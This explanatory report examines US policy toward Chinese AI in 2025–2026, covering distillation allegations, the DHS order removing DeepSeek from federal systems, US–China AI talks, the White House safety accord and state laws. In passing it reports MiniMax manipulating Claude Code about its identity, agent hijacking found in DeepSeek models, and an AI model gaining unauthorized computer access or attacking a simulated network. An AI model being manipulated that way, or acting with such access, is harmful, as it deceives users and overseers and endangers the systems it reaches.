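| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve software and customer-service skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product |
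| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve coding and agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

The companies allegedly got around American firms' regional blocks through a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations". They spread requests over several providers to avoid detection and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

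The dates in the allegation against DeepSeek are inconsistent. At least eight of the 12 American models on the list came out after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, so it cannot have used them to train that version. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but two of the listed models, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), also came out after the mid-2025 end of the period the agencies gave. The mistake makes the advisory weak evidence about the models that caused the shock, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent. Of the listed models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the likeliest teachers for those earlier DeepSeek models.

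The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's free open-weight models, so Moonshot did not need a false account or a proxy to use it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost "misleading" because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded work on data. Buying that data would have added little, since OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output in late 2024, so ten billion tokens would have cost about $100,000. If DeepSeek did distil American models, its main saving was not having to develop its own teacher model, and that saving can't be calculated from published prices.

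### How much distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Witnesses at the House Science hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025 had warned against dismissing Chinese advances as imitation.

The witnesses' warning fits DeepSeek's case better. A developer can copy a model's answers by asking it questions, but those answers do not include the software that let V3 train efficiently on H800s with slow connections. R1-Zero also learned to reason from problems whose answers simple rules could check, without worked examples from a teacher model. Outputs from American models may still have improved V3, on which R1-Zero was built, but nobody outside DeepSeek can measure by how much. The number of requests indicates how hard a company tried to collect answers, but it does not measure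 how much those answers improved its model.

Everyone involved has an interest in whether Chinese progress came mainly from copying. If it did, American companies can ask for protection, and officials can say that chip controls did not fail. Chinese companies would rather credit their engineers. The Associated Press reported in October that Beijing had dismissed the accusations.

The advisory imposes no penalties. The agencies asked American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less. Honest customers could also receive worse answers without being told. For example, a researcher who sends thousands of similar questions for a study may look like a distiller.

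### DeepSeek's missing place on the Entity List

An Entity List entry would have had more legal force. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with more than 100 other companies. These included the memory maker CXMT, which Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had wanted listed since February 2025. Publication normally follows such a decision, but by 17 June 2026 the administration had not published the names because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

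Accusations like those against DeepSeek usually put a company on the trade blacklist. According to Stan, a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The same official said it had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to obtain restricted chips.

The delay extended beyond DeepSeek. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to the Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan that month, and BIS then suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed firms. Asked about the pause, BIS said only that it used "many policy and enforcement tools" every day.

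BIS had probably still not published an Entity List entry for DeepSeek by October 2026. The Associated Press and Chinese state media covered the company's troubles that month and described other American measures, but neither mentioned an entry.

Listing would have changed less for DeepSeek than the word "blacklist" suggests. The company already needed a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips. An entry would extend that requirement to almost all American goods and technology, including ordinary processors and the kind of engineering help that Nvidia gave DeepSeek in 2024, and would make H200 licences harder to justify. But the list restricts only what Americans send to a company, so they could still download R1. And while the ownership rule remains suspended, an unlisted DeepSeek subsidiary might be able to buy what its parent could not.

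### The removal order

The DHS order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council receives warnings about a supplier from inside or outside the government, reviews public and secret information, and recommends whether to exclude the supplier or remove its products. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

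The government had barely used the law before. The intelligence director's office issued the first order under it in 2025, excluding Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order against DeepSeek, numbered 2026-01, is dated 24 July 2026. DHS made it public on 19 October, and the Federal Register printed it the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it requires two things of civilian agencies:

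- **Stop buying.** Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchases immediately, including from lists of approved products and online government markets.
- **Remove.** They must take DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products and certain third-party products off their systems immediately, or ask for an exception.

The order does not cover national security systems or those that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The defence act of December 2025 had already dealt with DeepSeek in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so the order mostly covers what the act left out.

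DHS based its case mainly on data security. It noted that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to companies' systems, and that officials' prompts could reveal useful intelligence. It also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order calls DeepSeek "privately-owned", which is more careful than OpenAI's description of the company as "state-controlled" in March 2025.

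Those reasons all apply to DeepSeek's app and website, but only the warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" also applies to a downloaded copy. Weights are lists of numbers, so ordinary malware would have to be in the program files that come with them, which an agency can inspect. Hidden behaviour in the weights is harder to rule out, but CAISI reported no evidence of any in its 2025 evaluation. The agent hijacking that CAISI measured was a better-documented reason to keep DeepSeek's older models away from government email.

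An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential task, and may propose other safeguards. CISA then decides whether the agency can keep the product. Bot Mutiny noted that the notice leaves unclear when the 60 days began. The deadline was 22 September if counted from 24 July, four weeks before the public learned of the order, but would be 19 December if counted from the order's printing. Agencies may have received the order in July, but a supplier that first read it in October could already have been too late to ask its agency for help.

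### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but does not define that phrase. The phrase could mean only products that contain a DeepSeek model, or anything made with the help of DeepSeek's technology.

| Product | How DeepSeek is involved | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's chatbot that runs R1 | Runs its model | Almost certainly |
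| A Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | Released by DeepSeek | Almost certainly |
| An American company's model trained partly on R1's answers | Taught by its model | Unclear |
| Accounting software whose programmers wrote some code with DeepSeek | Used as a tool | Yes, if read literally |
| A model trained with DeepSeek's published methods | Copied its ideas | Probably not, but "implementations" is vague |

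The reasons DHS gave support a narrow reading. Using DeepSeek to help write accounting software does not make the finished product send officials' questions to Hangzhou. But a cautious supplier may not want to rely on that argument.

Compliance will be hard to check under either reading. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) described third-party products as a major challenge to track. A company can rename a downloaded model, retrain it and sell it inside a larger product, and an agency may have no practical way to find out except by asking.

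The order does not ban private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) pointed out. It names only one developer, so civilian agencies could still buy models from the other five companies in the distillation advisory unless another rule prohibited it. John Moolenaar called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model" in his House Select Committee on the CCP statement on the order, and he wanted a bill covering all of these companies.

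### What contractors have to do

Federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online collection of rules, require private organisations to exclude a product only where an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. A standard contract clause bars contractors from supplying a banned product or using one to perform the contract, and requires them to check a government website for new orders while they work, according to the law firm PilieroMazza in *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

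It is not clear what counts as "use". After the Acronis order, the National Law Review wrote that contractors were left to guess. A company that runs DeepSeek to analyse an agency's documents is clearly using it for the contract, but one whose staff use it only to write advertisements for other customers probably is not. Many cases will fall between the two, such as when a programmer uses DeepSeek to test a software library that the company later includes in a federal project. The simplest way to avoid the risk is to ban DeepSeek throughout the company, so the order could reduce private use that it does not prohibit.

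Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua expected the ban to raise AI costs substantially for agencies and contractors, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. His prediction seems exaggerated for the agencies, since several had already blocked DeepSeek and all could use free American models such as gpt-oss. Contractors face the more serious cost of finding out what their suppliers' software contains.

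Ma argued more convincingly that the order would do little to slow the spread of Chinese open models elsewhere. Zhang cited CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of the tokens American companies used on the OpenRouter service in every week since 8 February 2026, and for as much as 46%.

### Beijing's reply and the 18-month wait

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and politicising trade and technology (Chan, 2026). The article's headline, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, was misleading, since the reply came from the Chinese government and DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment. China's Commerce Ministry said the order ignored the consensus between Trump and Xi, who were due to meet in Shenzhen the following month. The ministry promised "all necessary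 measures" against actions that caused substantive harm.

That condition may help explain why the removal order went ahead while the Entity List entry did not. DeepSeek had few federal sales to lose, and Beijing was in a weak position to demand that American civil servants use Chinese software. Blacklisting more than 100 Chinese firms would have disrupted their supplies and given Beijing a reason to restrict rare earths again. China was also tightening its own rules, and had proposed limits on exports of some advanced AI models the week before, according to Chan.

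On 29 January 2025, almost 18 months before Mullin's order, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi suggested barring federal purchases of AI based on Chinese models. Virginia's governor issued a state ban less than two weeks after their letter. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) noted that the ban also applied to contractors using state equipment and to anyone on the state's wireless networks.

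The federal process was slower partly because DHS could not act until a council had completed a review and made a recommendation. The matter also became less urgent once individual agencies had blocked the app and Congress had dealt with military and intelligence systems. The order probably changed little for employees of civilian agencies that had already blocked the app. Its larger effects are on agencies that had never issued a ban and on suppliers whose products contain DeepSeek's models under another name.

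## New talks with China and new safety commitments in 2026

In September 2026, a month before the public learned of the DeepSeek removal order, the Trump administration agreed to hold government talks on AI with Beijing and persuaded six American companies to sign safety commitments. It had avoided both steps the year before. Officials used the term "super intelligence" in connection with both, a term the administration now applies to all kinds of AI, including today's chatbots.

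### From the Beijing summit to an incident channel

In May 2026 Trump met Xi in Beijing, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, farm exports, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, and announces two joint boards for trade and investment. It does not mention AI, though the two leaders may have discussed it.

In talks in July, Washington objected to the distillation of AI models, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute continued in September, when three US security agencies publicly accused DeepSeek and five other companies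 of distillation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the talks, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. He proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately accept it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

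Beijing agreed within a week, while Xi was visiting Washington. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. The previous government talks on AI ended after one session in 2024.

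Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had yet explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. An AI incident can be much harder to recognise than a missile launch, which limits the comparison some people made with the Cold War "red telephone". If an AI agent broke into a power company's computers, investigators might need weeks to find out whether a government, a criminal or a malfunctioning system was responsible. A government that reported an accident at one of its own laboratories would also reveal what its models can do.

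Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, though mistrust would make it difficult. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. That is a good reason to open a channel even if its rules are vague, because officials who meet regularly can work out the definitions as they go.

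### The Shenzhen agreement on military AI

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement had covered only nuclear weapons.

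The wording of the new agreement determines how much further it goes, and Bessent gave three versions in one interview. He referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a warship's missile defences, which can fire automatically because people react too slowly. Under the last version, a general could approve an attack and then let drones choose their own targets.

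Bessent did not say how either country could check that the other complies. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a weapon whether it needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update can remove that requirement.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety in Shenzhen. The claim needs confirmation from a better source. The article also said the leaders had agreed to keep their trade truce, but AsiaOne wrote that a decision on the truce would probably wait until their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

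Bessent called the military agreement one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's account of his interview does not mention any session of the new dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. Officials may have been working on both in private, but there was little public sign of progress two months after the Washington summit.

| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed on AI | What they left open |
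|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing (Trump and Xi) | Nothing that the White House announced | Whether to resume talks |
| July talks | Nothing reported | The dispute over distillation |
| 20 September, New York (Bessent and He) | To keep talking about AI safety | The US proposal for incident notices |
| 24–26 September, Washington (Trump and Xi) | A dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count |
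| 19 November, Shenzhen (Trump and Xi) | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Exact wording and any checks |

### Restrictions outside the talks

Both governments kept restricting technology while they talked. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Bessent defended the curbs and said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

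In October Beijing had proposed limits on exports of some advanced Chinese AI models. The Chinese models most widely used abroad are open-weight, so the effect would depend on whether publishing weights online counts as exporting them. If it does, the rule could stop the kind of release that made DeepSeek famous, and would help American open models more than anything in Trump's AI Action Plan. It would also be somewhat at odds with Xi's message at APEC, where he urged leaders to unite behind open trade and technology development (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

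In 2025 Bessent described Nvidia's H20 chip as a bargaining counter. The 2026 AI safety talks left chips out, so either government could tighten its controls without ending the talks. The drawback was that the talks did not cover the chips, money and engineers that determine how fast each country's AI improves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue with China, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

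The companies promised four layers of oversight for their most advanced models, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They also promised protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers. Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

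The accord is voluntary. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) noted that the signatories left open turning it into law later. Biden's 2023 order legally required the largest developers to submit test reports, but did not require outside auditors. The accord therefore calls for more checking than Biden's order did, but gives the government less power to enforce it.

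Under a timetable the administration set on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Financial auditors check accounts against published accounting rules. Until similar rules exist for AI, auditors can do little more than check whether a company follows its own procedures. A company that picks and pays its auditor can also choose a lenient one.

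Trump used the same event to support rapid construction of data centres despite local opposition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair summary of the September text. The December dates made the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask in January if a company has hired an auditor.

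### Why the companies and officials acted

At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the public needed confidence that AI works as intended. Others in the industry worried more about how fast AI was improving. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him.

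These companies could slow down without a law, but each would risk losing customers to competitors that did not, so they wanted the government to set the pace for all of them. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Officials talked more about cyberattacks. Bessent called Chinese models that attackers were already using "dangerous". On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to other models. It thought the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

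That rise began at about the time of the accord, so it explains the December deadlines better than it explains the original promises. The abilities models showed in tests are a likelier reason for the September promises. In July, American and British testers saw the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 complete an attack on a simulated company network, and in August the White House told companies how it would vet their most advanced models for cybersecurity risks.

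In response to these developments, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models, while Amodei wanted time to make powerful models safe before using them to build stronger ones. A better American model can help defenders find flaws sooner, which supports Bessent's argument, but it does not help if the model itself behaves dangerously. The accord's promise about access to other computers was meant to reduce that risk.

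### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump's public position on AI safety moved several times in ten weeks:

- **14 September.** He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".
- **29 September.** He signed the accord.
- **4 October.** He announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- **Early November.** He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.
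- **19 November.** He told the leaders at APEC that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and then rejected attempts to regulate it.

News agencies disagreed about a key word in the last of these speeches. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on notes shared by White House reporters, quoted Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach reported that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, and Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, also used the phrase "globalist regulation".

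Trump would be ruling out most American safety laws if he opposed robust regulation, but only international control if he opposed globalist regulation. The second version would leave room for the domestic guardrails he had accepted earlier that month. It also better suits an audience of foreign leaders and matches what his science adviser told the United Nations in 2025. In both versions, Trump added that he would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

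Trump did not withdraw the accord or any existing rule. Two weeks later his task force set the deadlines for auditors, which suggests that his administration was prepared to do more than the speech described. His individual statements are a poor guide to its policy, but by autumn he was at least conceding that AI carried risks, whereas Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about safety.

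### State laws with legal force

Three states passed AI laws while the White House relied on promises. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but New York's governor signed one for frontier developers later that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
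| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois requirement will make compulsory what the six companies promised at the White House, but it will take effect a year after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

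The laws have gaps for low-cost models. California's law uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order, and DeepSeek's V3 was trained with far less. A developer can thus release a fairly capable model without falling under the law, and even if the law applied, a state would have trouble fining a company in Hangzhou. Critics can fairly say the burden falls mainly on American companies, but the main duties, publishing a plan and reporting accidents, are light compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

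### Would a slower pace hand China the lead?

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law for the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. Vance had made a similar complaint in Paris. Sacks had made a separate argument about competition in July, when he cited Kimi K3 in opposing an earlier Anthropic proposal. Trump raised the same concern when he made it a condition that guardrails not leave the country far behind.

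A rough estimate of that risk can start from CAISI's judgment that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed and American ones made no progress while they waited, each wait would use up between a quarter and three-eighths of that lead, and three or four would use up all of it. One delay looks manageable on this estimate, but a permanent rule would need either a larger lead or a similar commitment from China, which none of the year's meetings produced.

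The estimate probably overstates the loss, because American engineers could do other work during each wait. It also assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American models. If Chinese developers narrowed the gap mainly through distillation, as the unnamed official told Reuters, they would have less to copy while American companies held back their newest models. Officials who believe China advances mostly by copying therefore have a weaker case against a short delay than those who think Chinese engineers make their own discoveries.

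## Did the shock change policy? Tests and evidence

American AI policy changed a good deal between January 2025 and December 2026. To credit DeepSeek with a change, one has to show that something countable or datable moved, and that it would have moved less, or later, without V3 and R1. The claim that DeepSeek "pushed Washington into a race" is too vague to check in this way, because it merges four kinds of change:

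- faster building, meaning more power, land or money for data centres than officials and companies had already planned
- tighter limits on China, meaning fewer or slower chips for Chinese buyers, or less use of Chinese AI in the United States
- less safety regulation, meaning fewer legal duties on developers to test their models and report the results
- fewer talks, meaning fewer government meetings and agreements on AI with other countries

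Between January 2025 and December 2026, Washington loosened its limits on chip sales to China while tightening its limits on DeepSeek's software. At the start of that period, the fastest Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could normally buy was the H20. By the end, BIS was willing to license the much faster H200.

### Three tests

The first test is whether officials had planned an action before 27 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek", uses 27 January as the date of the event because mainstream attention peaked then. That date also fits the political response, except that the Navy banned DeepSeek's models on 24 January.

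The second test is whether the people behind an action cited DeepSeek, in the document or in the debate about it. This test can overstate or understate DeepSeek's influence. David Sacks cited R1 to defend revoking Biden's AI order, but Trump had promised to revoke it before V3 existed. An official could also have had DeepSeek in mind without mentioning it.

The third test is whether other causes would have produced the action anyway. The main alternatives are a new administration, its campaign promises, the trade war and industry donors. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This test takes the most judgement, because nobody can observe what Washington would have done without DeepSeek.

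| Action | Direction | Planned before 27 January 2025? | Who cited DeepSeek? | Main rival cause | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 January 2025: revocation and replacement of Biden's AI order | Less safety regulation | Yes | Sacks, afterwards | Campaign promise | Yes |
| 24 January–March 2025: bans at the Navy, NASA and Commerce | Tighter on China | No | The agencies | Older distrust of Chinese apps | Overtaken by wider bans |
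| 11 February 2025: refusal to sign the Paris statement | Fewer talks | Unclear | Nobody on record | New administration | Not reversed |
| 9 April 2025: licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter on China | Only a general review | Members of Congress who wanted it | Large Chinese orders | Yes, but officials grant licences |
| 13 May 2025: withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser chip exports | No | Senators who wanted to keep the rule | Complaints from industry and allies | Yes |
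| 3 June 2025: conversion of the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | Less safety regulation | Partly | Nobody on record | New administration | Yes |
| 14 July 2025: promise of H20 licences | Looser on China | No | Nvidia | Trade talks | Yes |
| 23 July 2025: AI Action Plan | Faster building, less regulation | Yes | Companies, in their comments | New administration | Yes, but nonbinding |
| 23 July 2025: order on faster permits | Faster building | In outline | Nobody on record | Campaign promise | Yes |
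| 8 December 2025: approval of H200 sales | Looser on China | No | Critics of the sales | Lobbying by Nvidia | Yes, though Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| 11 December 2025: order against state AI laws | Less safety regulation | No | Outside supporters | Industry lobbying | Yes |
| 18 December 2025: ban in military and intelligence systems | Tighter on China | No | Congress, in the law | Older distrust of Chinese technology | Yes |
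| 24 July 2026: removal order for civilian agencies | Tighter on China | No | Homeland Security, in the order | Older distrust of Chinese technology | Yes |
| 25 September 2026: AI dialogue with China | More talks | No | Nobody on record | Fear of cyberattacks | Agreed, but no session reported |
| 29 September 2026: White House safety accord | More safety oversight | No | Nobody on record | Models' hacking abilities | Yes, but voluntary |
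| 16 November 2026: limits on renting out chips abroad | Tighter on China | Yes, in a 2024 House bill | Nobody on record | Earlier bills | Yes |

The government named DeepSeek in only three of the measures in this table, and those three keep the company's products out of government systems. In the disputes over the Diffusion Rule and the H200, the people who cited DeepSeek most prominently lost. If the shock had determined chip policy, they would probably have won more often.

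The table is a selection, and counting each agency and state ban separately would make DeepSeek look more influential. The "planned" column also does not show the degree to which each measure was planned. The H20 row, for example, relies on a general review from a trade memorandum of 20 January, in which Trump asked officials to "review the United States export control system", as the Internet Governance Project noted. He also asked how to close loopholes that let technology reach strategic rivals, so the memorandum leaned towards tighter controls, but it did not mention the H20.

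### A well-supported case: the military ban

DeepSeek's influence is clearest in the defence act of December 2025, which bars the company's AI from military and intelligence systems. Members of Congress introduced bills against DeepSeek within weeks of the fall in share prices. Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the first device ban, said the country could not risk the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrating the devices of our government officials", according to Fortune's *U.S. legislators move to ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025). The law names both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, a hedge fund Congress would have had little reason to mention if R1 had failed.

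By early February 2025, Australia and Taiwan had blocked DeepSeek on government devices and Italy had banned it on privacy grounds, GZERO Media reported. None of the three had changed government that January, so the change of American president cannot explain the restrictions they had in common with Washington. All four governments were responding to a popular Chinese chatbot that stored its users' data in China.

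The main rival explanation is that Congress already distrusted Chinese technology. That distrust explains why the ban took a form similar to earlier measures against TikTok and Huawei, and why both parties accepted it so easily. It explains the timing less well, because TikTok had been banned from federal devices for two years without a similar law on Chinese AI. DeepSeek gave Congress a target and a reason to act in 2025.

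### A weak case: the order against state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws passes the first test, because overriding those laws was not yet federal policy in January. The R Street Institute's February 2025 essay *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* criticized Trump's then-new AI order and recent congressional reports for not addressing state rules, and cited DeepSeek to argue for a national framework. Adam Thierer repeated the request to Congress in April. In May, the House voted to suspend most state AI rules for ten years.

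The argument that AI regulation would help China predates DeepSeek, although the sequence of events fits the idea that DeepSeek started the campaign. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, a bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reported. Companies also had a more immediate reason to want one federal rule, with or without DeepSeek. Well over 600 AI bills were introduced in the first weeks of 2025, most of them in the states, according to the R Street essay. That was almost as many as in all of 2024.

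For the rest of the year, the companies kept pushing to override state rules. This was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). R1 may have helped supporters win some House votes, but the other causes seem enough to explain the order.

### The problem with comparing 2024 and 2025

Counting something before and after 27 January looks like the obvious way to measure the shock. Such a count mixes several effects:

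change = effect of DeepSeek + effect of the new administration + effect of everything else

The comparison gives only the total and leaves three unknowns. Federal law required the largest American developers to report on their models until 20 January 2025, but no longer did a week later. Comparing December with February would therefore attribute this change to DeepSeek, although Trump had promised it in 2023.

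Trump's second term was only a week old when share prices fell, so studying that term alone does little to separate the effect of the DeepSeek shock from that of the new president. It is more useful to study people or governments that experienced the shock but not the change of president. This works for the device bans but less well for safety policy, because Washington influences its allies. Britain kept the same government, yet it too refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit and removed the word "safety" from its institute's name that February. Its ministers might have been reacting to DeepSeek, to Trump or to neither.

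### What researchers have counted in Congress

There appears to be no published count of how often members of Congress said "DeepSeek", "China" or "safety" before and after January 2025, whether in the Congressional Record, hearings or bills. The raw material for such a count exists. The software company Quorum analysed 618,545 posts by members for its *2025 Congress on X*, but its published findings cover general habits and trends on the platform.

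*What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, is the closest thing to a census of views on AI in Congress. It used one AI model to search the web for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. On the scale for China, 0 meant that a member did not treat China as relevant and 100 meant that it was the member's only motive. Most members with a record on AI brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to treat it as their only motive. Only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously.

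The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, and the author called the scores noisy. The scores also cover a single moment, so they cannot show whether any member's position changed. Comparing them with scores for the same members' statements from 2024 would rule out turnover in Congress as the cause of any change, but not the effect of a new president on what members of each party say.

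Other studies analyse the language of AI policy qualitatively. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism". In one hearing, a witness argued against regulation by warning senators not to copy China's state-driven approach. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that competition began to displace safety after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. It cites the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, where governments added innovation to the agenda.

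Ted Cruz made this argument as early as 2016, when he warned that "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia could endanger national security, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026). When Chuck Schumer presented his plan for AI legislation in June 2023, he said "innovation must be our north star", a line that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes as an example of arms-race thinking in both parties. These studies show that politicians talked this way before R1, but not how much more often they did so afterwards, because the studies interpret selected passages and do not measure how common such language was.

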